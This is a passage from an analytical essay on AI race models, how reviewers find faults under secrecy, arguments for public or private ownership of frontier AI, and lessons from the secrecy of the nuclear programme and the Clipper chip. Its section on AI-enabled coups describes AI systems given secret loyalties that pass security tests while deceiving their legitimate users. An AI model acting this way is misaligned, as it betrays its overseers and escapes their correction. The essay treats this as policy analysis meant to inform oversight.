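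Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one state races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, has these last two numbers the wrong way round.)

With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. The paper therefore argues that an agreement could work even with imperfect inspections. But the threshold depends heavily on what a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in two. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

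Other papers do assume a prisoner's dilemma. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), states care more about being ahead of a rival than about safety, because defeat is a more immediate danger than misalignment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is largely about what governments believe. If leaders thought alignment was easy, they would see little danger in winning, and Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states are well informed would fail where their argument most depends on it.

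The assumption of a decisive advantage also limits the argument to a race to superintelligence. The models the Pentagon buys today do not give it dominance over China. A defence monopoly that resulted from civilian safety rules, with no attempt to win decisively, would not necessarily provoke an attack.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state could not keep such a project secret, because rivals can observe large data centres, power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. That seems reasonable while training requires very large facilities, though they admit that distributed training or more efficient methods could make a project harder to detect. They hope the same visibility would help states verify an agreement to hold back. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the model inside is aligned, so a rival government could discover a secret project whose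 faults remain hidden from alignment researchers.

### Hiding faults from reviewers

The race models treat secrecy as hiding capability from rivals and leave out the people who might find a fault in an AI system. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level directly, so they always know how safe they are. A real developer may believe that its system is safe because nobody has yet found what is wrong with it.

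A simple calculation shows how secrecy could affect the search for faults. If *n* reviewers work independently and each has probability *p* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Reviewers | Chance for each | Chance that someone finds the fault | The same, if 30% of faults are invisible to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with ordinary access | 2% | 98% | 69% |
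| 10 with ordinary access | 2% | 18% | 13% |
| 5 with deep access | 30% | 83% | 58% |

If a project became secret, kept only 10 of its 200 reviewers and gave them no better access than before, it would probably miss a given fault. Five reviewers with deep access, for example to the weights and training records, would do as well as 89 with ordinary access. But to match all 200, each of the five would need about a 55 percent chance of finding the fault. Audit experiments can help show how much a reviewer's chances improve with deeper access.

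The formula assumes that reviewers miss faults independently of one another. Real reviewers often share blind spots because they have similar training or use the same tests. The last column assumes that 30 percent of faults cannot be found by anyone in the group. All three groups then do worse, and the chance of finding a fault cannot exceed 70 percent, however many similar reviewers the project adds.

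The size of the blind spot could also differ between groups. Five cleared reviewers from the same agency might think more alike than 200 researchers at different universities and companies, so choosing people with different backgrounds could matter as much as adding more people. But limited access can create a blind spot too. All 200 outside researchers could miss a fault that left traces only in the training records, while one cleared reviewer with those records might find it.

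## Arguments for public and for private ownership

The owner of a frontier developer has a large say in who may examine its models, and therefore in whether a project ends up with five reviewers or 200. People who argue about nationalization talk more about money, war and political power than about reviewers. Still, their proposals have different answers to four questions that matter for safety:

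- Who could misuse the system?
- Who could stop it?
- Who has an incentive to find its faults?
- Who could protect it from thieves?

In 2026, the debate over who should own frontier AI moved from specialist circles into ordinary politics. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in June that momentum was with the people who want to nationalize the leading laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused in public that it might be better if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) were a government project. Some supporters of public ownership picture a guarded defence site, while others picture a civilian agency that publishes its work.

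### A project run for national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a defence project in 2024. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without the government buying them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

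Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks the alternatives are worse. His best argument is about theft. He doubts that any private company could protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. A government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built for classified material, limit their freedom to leave, and guard the data centres. Companies can do some of this, but they lack a state's intelligence about foreign spies. However, the same measures would keep out most outside reviewers, and constant monitoring would make it harder for employees to report a fault to anyone outside the project.

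Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. In his view, courts, laws and generals who can refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments. He adds in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He does not apply this point to government, but if AI also replaced many of the officers and officials who might refuse a president's illegal order, the state would lose part of the restraint he relies on.

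To show why someone must be able to stop the system, Aschenbrenner imagines a week in which alignment measurements look ambiguous and researchers want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks competing companies would probably carry on, whereas a government with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. But the officials running a government project would have promised to win a race, so they would have a reason to play down a worrying test result. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle this well. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, so that Congress at least knows the project exists.

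No such merger had taken place by late 2026.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed a similar idea. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre firms, and for the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. It did not propose to take over any company. The firms would have remained the owners and could have kept selling to civilians.

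The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". A year later, the commission put a priority recommendation on the technology race with China, including AI, in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Outsiders will find that recommendation harder to assess.

A project that nobody can steal from may still be open to sabotage, as Katzke and Futerman warned. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how rivals might escalate from spying to cyberattacks on training runs, and finally to attacks on the data centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a standoff that resembles nuclear deterrence, in which each state holds back because others could wreck its project. A private company with government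 backing might provoke the same attacks if it seemed close to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors do want the state closely involved in other ways, such as controlling where advanced chips go and helping to protect weights.

### A civilian public agency

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the US government take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. Public bodies similar to the national laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees.

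A federal agency that developed AI would have no share price to protect, so it would have less reason to rush a release or hide a fault from investors. Schneier and Sanders also expect its models to be open and transparent, which would let outside researchers look for problems. Congress could stop a training run by refusing to fund it.

But public bodies also have reasons to hide their faults, such as protecting their budgets and their managers' careers. The agency's managers would probably answer to the president, who could misuse the models or pressure the people testing them. Schneier and Sanders say little about theft. If the agency published its weights, there would be little left to steal, but it could not prevent others from misusing them. If it kept them secret, it would need some of Aschenbrenner's security measures and would be less open than Schneier and Sanders promise.

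Calling the agency a "national laboratory" would not be enough to keep it civilian, since Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, is one too. The Pentagon would still want the best available models, and a later president or Congress could give the agency defence work. Schneier and Sanders would also align salaries with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, but those who left might include the researchers best able to find faults. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, but none of these has built a frontier model.

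Their plan also depends on a financial collapse that has not happened. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman would use such a collapse differently. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, November 2025), he proposed that when AI companies asked for a bailout, the government should use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices close to confiscation. It could also put the companies into receivership under managers it chooses. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, because the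 issue is whether they or the public are sovereign.

The constitutional rule on compensation is an obstacle to Ackerman's plan, and he concedes that the Act may not allow outright nationalization. The larger problem for alignment oversight may be that the Act gives power to the president and the Pentagon, when Ackerman wants to move it from billionaires to the public. He counts on the military's control of data centres to make a takeover hard to reverse in court. He hopes the takeover would eventually help turn the arms and surveillance industries to civilian work, but his plan has no step that would make the military hand over what it had taken. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the same side of politics that public ownership does not guarantee democracy, because elites could keep control of the technology.

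### How AI could make a coup easier

Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both fear chief executives with too much power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which the research organization Forethought published, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this fear to presidents and generals. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians. Their refusal has stopped some attempts.
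2. Advanced AI could do these people's work, so their refusal would matter much less.
3. The people who train an AI system, or give it its instructions, could make it loyal to one person, either openly or in secret.
4. A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.
5. A very small group, perhaps even one person, could therefore take power in an established democracy.

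History supports the claim about refusal. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

The claim that AI could replace such people is a forecast. Today's models can write software and analyse intelligence, but they cannot occupy a capital. A coup by machines alone would need large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons. But a plotter might reduce the risk of exposure enough to go ahead by replacing only the staff who would notice the preparations, or the engineers who could switch the system off.

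Secret loyalty is an alignment problem as well as a political one. Davidson and his co-authors imagine military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Such robots would do what one insider intended while deceiving their legitimate users. Reviewers would therefore have to look for hidden loyalties as well as accidental faults. In a secret project, the person who planted the loyalty might also choose the reviewers.

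Sole access to frontier models depends most on who owns them and how many projects there are. A company's chief executive who attempted a coup would have to defeat the state, including its armed forces. A president who commanded those forces and controlled the only frontier project would face fewer obstacles. But legislators and judges have more authority to inspect a public project than a private one, if they know it exists.

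Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for both cases. AI projects should write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their best models with several independent groups. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A plotter would then have to persuade or deceive more people, but more people would also have access to powerful models, which would create more places to steal them from.

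An earlier Forethought paper, *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), considers whether Western governments should merge their AI developers. Hadshar, writing up joint work with Davidson, finds that a merger would end the race between Western companies but might lead China to speed up. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a government could protect one project better than several, but a single project would attract more determined spies. The clearest drawback is concentrated power, since no rival Western developer would be left to act as a check. Hadshar tentatively opposes a merger but considers it more important to design good rules for whichever arrangement emerges. Someone who thinks theft is more likely than a coup could reasonably favor a merger, because there are no past cases of either involving superhuman AI to judge from.

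### The case for private developers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both full public ownership and government shareholdings. He argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that companies would focus on pleasing those officials. His main example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control US airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board, concluded that it favoured the existing airlines so strongly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

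The board regulated private airlines but did not own them, so the example also counts against close regulation of private AI companies, which could grow just as comfortable with their regulators. Still, an agency that owned a laboratory would have an even stronger interest in its success, because it would be judging its own product.

Thierer cites a more recent case of direct political pressure, in which the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He warns that officials with a similar stake in an AI company could influence what its models tell people. Reviewers would then have trouble telling whether a slanted answer came from a fault or a political instruction.

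Some on the left share his worry about conflicts of interest. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on Schneier's website, argues that a government with shares in AI companies would have a motive to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it is inappropriate. The treasury would lose money if a fault lowered the share price.

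Private owners also have mixed incentives. They can lose customers and be sued if a model fails, but they can also lose the market if they release it late. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning in a filing to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies use such filings to protect themselves against lawsuits, so they list unlikely dangers along with likely ones. Even so, Anthropic is telling investors that failing to verify a model would not necessarily stop it from releasing the model.

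A company can withdraw its own model but not a competitor's, so private ownership needs a regulator that can. Thierer would accept rules that apply to everyone, though he objects to licensing and lengthy reviews. Anthropic has gone further and, according to Ackerman, drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads these thresholds as permission for anything smaller, but the bill would still let the government stop a dangerous model without owning any part of its developer.

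Thierer does not explain how competing private laboratories would resist a foreign intelligence service. He expects political control to slow American companies in their competition with China. The AI Now Institute, which is far more critical of those companies, agrees that national monopolies do not necessarily make a country competitive.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski objects to closed access, whoever imposes it. In July 2026, he was criticizing private companies. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could secretly degrade Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, and it reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make that decision. He sees safety as a matter of correcting errors, which works best when many talented people can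 openly challenge assumptions, as they have in medicine and aviation.

This supports having many reviewers, but it does not remove the danger of misuse, which Konwinski accepts is real. An engineer cannot copy an aircraft from its crash report, whereas anyone with a model's weights can run the model. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to the most advanced models. He admits it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. Without their cooperation, its researchers would probably study weaker models than the ones that matter most.

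### Control through rules, contracts and shares

A government that chooses soft nationalization has four main groups of levers:

- **Management:** It can place inspectors inside a company or influence who joins the board.
- **Operations:** It can limit training runs, vet customers or decide who gets scarce computing power.
- **Security:** It can require background checks, restrict what researchers publish and stop them from joining foreign rivals.
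- **Money:** It can buy shares, cap profits or impose special taxes.

These levers are usually easier to use than a takeover. Google's AI laboratory, for example, is so closely tied to the rest of the company that separating the two would be slow and expensive. Officials also care more about some uses, such as cyber operations, than about who owns a chatbot. The practical obstacles would seem smaller if officials came to believe superintelligence was near. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

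Soft nationalization could combine a state's protection against spies with a company's ability to attract researchers. Both the company and the government could stop a model, but if neither had a clear duty to do so, each could wait for the other to act or blame the other afterwards. Officials who relied on a model for intelligence work would also have less reason to publicize its faults.

#### Government shares

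In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI companies might give the United States stakes that "could be given to the American public". The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders calls for a much larger share in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argues that the public should benefit from the wealth because these companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. His plan includes seats on company boards, according to the LPE Project.

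The size of a stake says little about how much control comes with it:

| Company or plan | Government's share | Say in company decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | About 10% | No board seat, and it votes with the board on most matters |
| US Steel, 2025 | One special share | A veto over certain decisions, such as plant closures |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | 5% | Unclear |
| Sanders's plan, 2026 | 50% of the largest AI companies | Board seats |

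The Intel stake cost billions of dollars and gives the government less say than its single share in US Steel does. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI on Intel's terms would bring in money if the company did well, but it would not let officials delay a model or read its test results. A special share could give them those powers for almost nothing, if its terms covered releases and safety records. None of the American stakes is known to include such terms.

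Board members appointed by the public could ask awkward questions about safety, but they would usually have to keep the answers confidential, and they would owe duties to the company. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that once the government owns shares, people will fight over who uses the power that comes with them and for what. Both could be right, because shares bought under one president would pass to the next.

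### China: private companies under strong state control

China's government can direct private developers in many ways without owning them, so it has little need to take them over. The Cairo Review describes this approach as state steering. The authorities register models, review companies' cybersecurity, allocate computing power, award public contracts and arrange partnerships with state-owned firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed that private companies have an important place in the economy.

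Some of China's tools resemble those in the American debate. In 2021, a state-backed entity took a 1 percent "golden share" in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops AI models, and gained the right to appoint a director. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law goes further, requiring organizations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work. On paper, a laboratory asked for such help would have less room to refuse than Anthropic had with the Pentagon. It is not publicly known how often the authorities have used the law on AI developers.

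Beijing also limits where people and companies may go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. These limits help keep knowledge in the country, which is part of what Aschenbrenner wanted for the United States. They probably also make it harder for Chinese researchers to discuss a model's faults with foreign colleagues.

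The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, in contrast to Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. However, Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. Both accounts can be true because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military unit can download a model and run it without the company's help or knowledge. A tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy, not what it used or how well it worked.

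The US-China commission's 2026 report says the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. This would make sense if the military planned to run or train large models itself, but it does not show whether private laboratories were helping.

Chinese officials could probably stop a company's service quickly, and they can demand access that American officials have to negotiate for. They could also misuse the models with little resistance from courts or employees. They have the power to review models for faults but may not look for misalignment, since the reviews also serve censorship and industrial policy. Outsiders know little about how the authorities test models for military use, or what happens when a model fails.

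The Cairo Review expects harder measures only in exceptional conditions, such as an indispensable laboratory resisting instructions on military work or a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, it expects licences, mandatory access and direct orders to come before formal seizure.

### What ownership settles

Ownership determines who appoints the managers, receives the profits and bears the losses. It can also change which laws apply. For example, a laboratory that became a federal agency would no longer be subject to New York's RAISE Act, and officials could classify its models more easily. But the public could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private companies. Classified records are exempt, so this right would be much more useful at a civilian agency than in a defence project.

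Rules other than ownership determine who may test a model, see its training records, publish the results or delay its use. A public laboratory or a private contractor could invite 200 outside researchers or none. Security also depends on how well the owner vets staff and protects data centres, and governments have lost secrets too. Congress could give reviewers the same access under either form of ownership. If it nationalized a developer without guaranteeing that access, the new managers would decide whom to let in.

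## What nuclear weapons and cryptography show about safety review in secret

From 1947, the United States kept its nuclear materials, reactors and bomb factories under state ownership, controlled by a single federal agency that did much of its work in secret. The agency's record gives some idea of how a nationalized AI project might treat its own safety problems. The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the government proposed in 1993, is a smaller case but easier to interpret, because three groups with different access examined parts of the same system and published what they found.

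### The state monopoly on atomic energy

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, mainly the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode. It moved this work from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body. The rule that nuclear weapons data is secret from the moment it is created also dates from this Act.

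Private inventors also lost patent rights. The Act's patent section, reprinted in *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585*, barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or using it in weapons. It revoked existing patents of this kind, with just compensation. The Act also banned possessing or transferring fissionable material without the Commission's permission, and Congress kept this ban when it amended the Act in *Public Law 235* (1951). A government that wanted sole possession of a frontier model would have to take similar steps with the model's weights.

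The full monopoly lasted less than ten years. In 1954, Congress rewrote the Act to declare that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses and to let private companies run reactors under licences from the Commission. The government kept the weapons, and until 1964 it also owned the fuel inside private reactors. The 1954 version, with later amendments, is still the basis of American nuclear regulation, according to the National Academies' *The McMahon Act*.

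The Commission now had to both promote the nuclear power industry and decide whether its reactors were safe. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the Commission's own experts questioned its assumptions about emergency cooling, and critics accused it of playing down such doubts. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, while research and weapons production went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

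Civilian reactors gained a separate regulator, but the agency that ran the weapons plants still judged their safety itself.

### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

Doctors in the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into hospital patients to study how the body retains and excretes it, which would help protect the workers who handled it. They did not expect the patients to benefit. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited this problem when it opened in January 1947, and it had no documents showing that the patients had consented.

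Hymer Friedell, a former medical official of the Manhattan Project, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because he thought the secrecy rules allowed it. The Atomic Energy Commission refused. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter from a presidential committee's 1995 report on the human radiation experiments, quotes a declassification officer who feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow. In July 1947, two division directors at Argonne National Laboratory also thought that release would not harm the national interest, but the Commission still refused.

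Colonel O. G. Haywood put this attitude in writing on April 17, 1947. In a memo transcribed by the blogger Valtin (2012), he told officials to classify as secret documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". A note in DOE's *Human Radiation Experiments* shows that staff at first applied the order so strictly that it covered even routine radiation checks on plant workers. Another officer, Colonel Cooney, thought it should cover only experiments that deliberately put material into people's bodies.

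The Commission adopted better rules for future experiments. In letters written in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, said that experiments on patients must offer some hope of benefit and that the patients must consent. But officials also used these conditions to decide which older experiments they could declassify. All 17 plutonium injections before Wilson's letters failed both conditions, so the reports stayed secret. Anyone judging the programme by its declassified experiments would have seen only those that met the rules. An AI agency that released only the tests its models had passed would create the same false impression.

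The secrecy also kept useful evidence from other scientists. A 1950 report on the injections became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. In other cases, officials only wanted to delay publication. In *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese* (1958), Morse Salisbury asked a colleague to agree that a book about Marshall Islanders exposed to radiation should not come out until about August. An admiral had advised that publishing it during a series of bomb tests could turn world opinion against the tests.

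President Clinton set up the committee in 1994, and it identified almost 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to cause harm. The committee recommended an apology and compensation where officials had kept information from subjects or their families to avoid embarrassment or legal liability. The current classification order forbids secrecy for such reasons. In 1996, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people, about fifty years after the injections.

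### One switch at Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), an explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. One bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as they would have in a deliberate drop.

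Eight years later, Parker F. Jones, supervisor of the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia National Laboratories, analysed the accident in an internal memo. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reports that the bomb had four safety mechanisms. One was useless in the air and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Jones thought an electrical jolt could easily have shorted that switch, according to Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*.

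*Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) explains that Jones wrote the memo to assess a popular account of the accident and corrected its exaggerations, such as its overstatement of the bomb's power. He does not seem to have been trying to cause a sensation. The public could not read his assessment until 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

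Senior officials had known about the danger much earlier. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues in a closed meeting that only luck had prevented a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon nevertheless kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The flights stopped only after another bomber crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in January 1968, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). Better access for reviewers would not have helped much, because the people in charge already knew about the fault and accepted the risk. Because of secrecy, they did not have to defend that choice to the people living under the flight paths.

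### Contamination at the weapons plants

Private contractors ran the plants that made plutonium, uranium parts and finished warheads. The government paid them to produce weapons and also judged whether they were working safely.

The Hanford site in Washington State released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in the 1940s. People who lived downwind began to learn how much only in 1986, when the Department of Energy made about 19,000 pages of records public. The Fernald plant in Ohio leaked uranium dust and contaminated nearby wells. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, plutonium escaped through fires and leaking waste drums. Cleaning up the whole U.S. nuclear weapons complex will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

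In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with up to five members and its own engineers. Its staff can enter secret plants and read their records. The board sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must accept or reject them publicly, and it alerts the president if it finds an imminent threat. However, it cannot fine a contractor or close a plant.

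Other parts of the government had stronger powers. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, and the contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Secrecy did not exempt the plant from criminal law, but the raid came decades after the first contamination.

### Safety work that succeeded in secret

Some safety work on secret nuclear systems went much better. Sandia, where Jones worked, designed most of the parts of American nuclear weapons that are not themselves nuclear. In 1968, the Pentagon adopted a target that an accident should have less than a one in a million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers then developed a safety system that first entered service in 1977. It works in three ways:

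- A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that fire the weapon.
- Switches in the barrier close only when they receive a complicated signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- If the weapon burns, essential parts of the firing circuit fail before the barrier does.

The new system addressed the danger revealed at Goldsboro, where one simple switch had prevented a nuclear detonation. But Sandia could not make the armed forces use it. In 1974, Sandia warned the Atomic Energy Commission that some older bombs might not be safe in an accident and recommended upgrading or retiring them. Many stayed in service through the 1980s because the military had other uses for the money.

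In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the arsenal. They had clearances and access to the weapons laboratories. New three-dimensional simulations there had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than earlier estimates suggested. Foster had once directed one of those laboratories, so not every member was an outsider, but the panel answered to Congress and published an unclassified report that December.

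The panel supported people inside the system who had been asking for changes for years. That June, while the panel was still working, the Pentagon removed one type of missile from bombers on alert after the laboratory directors raised concerns. The panel had less effect on the Navy, which kept the W88, a submarine warhead with conventional explosives close to rocket fuel, even though the panel questioned its design.

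The naval reactor programme has perhaps the best safety record. The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme for over thirty years and kept responsibility for design, training and operation in one office. The office's shipyard inspectors reported directly to headquarters, and the office could shut down a reactor or remove an unfit operator. Since 1982, the director has served an eight-year term, longer than most presidents stay in office. Civilian reactor experts have also reviewed some of the designs.

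Most of this record comes from the Navy itself, but a serious reactor accident would have been hard to hide for seventy years. The Soviet navy, which was at least as secretive, had several such accidents. In 1961, a cooling failure on the submarine *K-19* killed eight crew members within weeks, and in 1985 an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten people. The two navies differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that secrecy alone did not determine how safe their reactors were.

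### What the successes had in common

| Reviewers | Separate from those running the work? | Own technical experts? | Power to stop it? | Public findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, on radiation experiments | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sandia's weapon safety staff | Partly | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Drell panel | Mostly | Yes, with help from the laboratories | No | Yes |
| Naval reactor programme | No | Yes | Yes | Few |
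| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |

All of these bodies had technical expertise. It was probably necessary, since a reviewer who could not analyse a firing circuit would have had to take the designer's word for it. But it was not enough by itself, as the Commission had capable doctors and still hid their experiments.

Independence mattered most when the answer would embarrass the reviewers' employer. The Commission's officials were judging whether to expose their own agency to a lawsuit. The Drell panel had much less to lose from criticizing the arsenal, and it could take its concerns to legislators who controlled the budget.

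The naval programme is an exception, because it largely oversaw itself. A reactor accident would have killed its own sailors and might have led ports to refuse its ships, so its leaders had strong reasons to find faults early. They could also stop work at once, without persuading another agency. The Commission had that power too and used it to halt some human experiments, but it could do so without admitting anything about past ones.

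No body on the list had both full independence and the power to stop work. The safety board, which came closest to an outside inspector, has had to rely on publicity and on the Secretary of Energy's willingness to respond. Some current proposals for AI oversight copy features of these bodies.

### Three reviews of the Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls so well that the police could not listen in. The government persuaded the company to use a new chip instead, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The chip, called Clipper, would protect calls from everyone except investigators with legal authority. It worked in five steps:

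1. The two telephones agree on a temporary 80-bit key for the call.
2. The sender's chip encrypts a copy of this key with a permanent key of its own. Two federal agencies each keep half of that permanent key.
3. The chip puts the encrypted copy into a 128-bit packet, along with its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting a faulty or fake packet). It then encrypts the whole packet.
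4. The receiver's chip will not decrypt the call until it gets a packet with a correct checksum.
5. Investigators who intercept the packet read the serial number, obtain the two halves of the permanent key and recover the key for the call.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had designed Skipjack, the cipher that scrambled the calls. Skipjack was classified Secret, and many cryptographers distrusted it, partly because a secret design could contain a hidden weakness.

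#### What the cleared panel examined

The government invited eleven outside experts to study Skipjack if they obtained a security clearance. Six declined. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the review by the other five, who first met on June 21 and issued their report on July 28, just over five weeks later.

Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher to the panel, including the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break it. The panel also ran its own tests. It looked for patterns in the scrambled text, tried known methods of attack and compared Skipjack with ciphers that protect classified data. Some tests ran on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff.

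The panel found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. To estimate the risk from trying every key, it compared Skipjack with DES, the standard civilian cipher of the time. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer, so there were 2<sup>24</sup> times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

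Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that repeating the NSA's evaluation would have taken many years of labour, so they concentrated on checking how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They were not entirely independent, since one member worked for AT&T on the telephone device that would use the chip and another worked at Sandia, a government laboratory.

The outside experts also postponed assessing the rest of the system, including the packet that gave investigators access, because parts of it were still being designed. They planned to cover it in a final report, which does not seem to have appeared. A reader who knew only that the experts had approved the cipher could easily have thought they had approved Clipper as a whole.

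#### What Blaze found without a clearance

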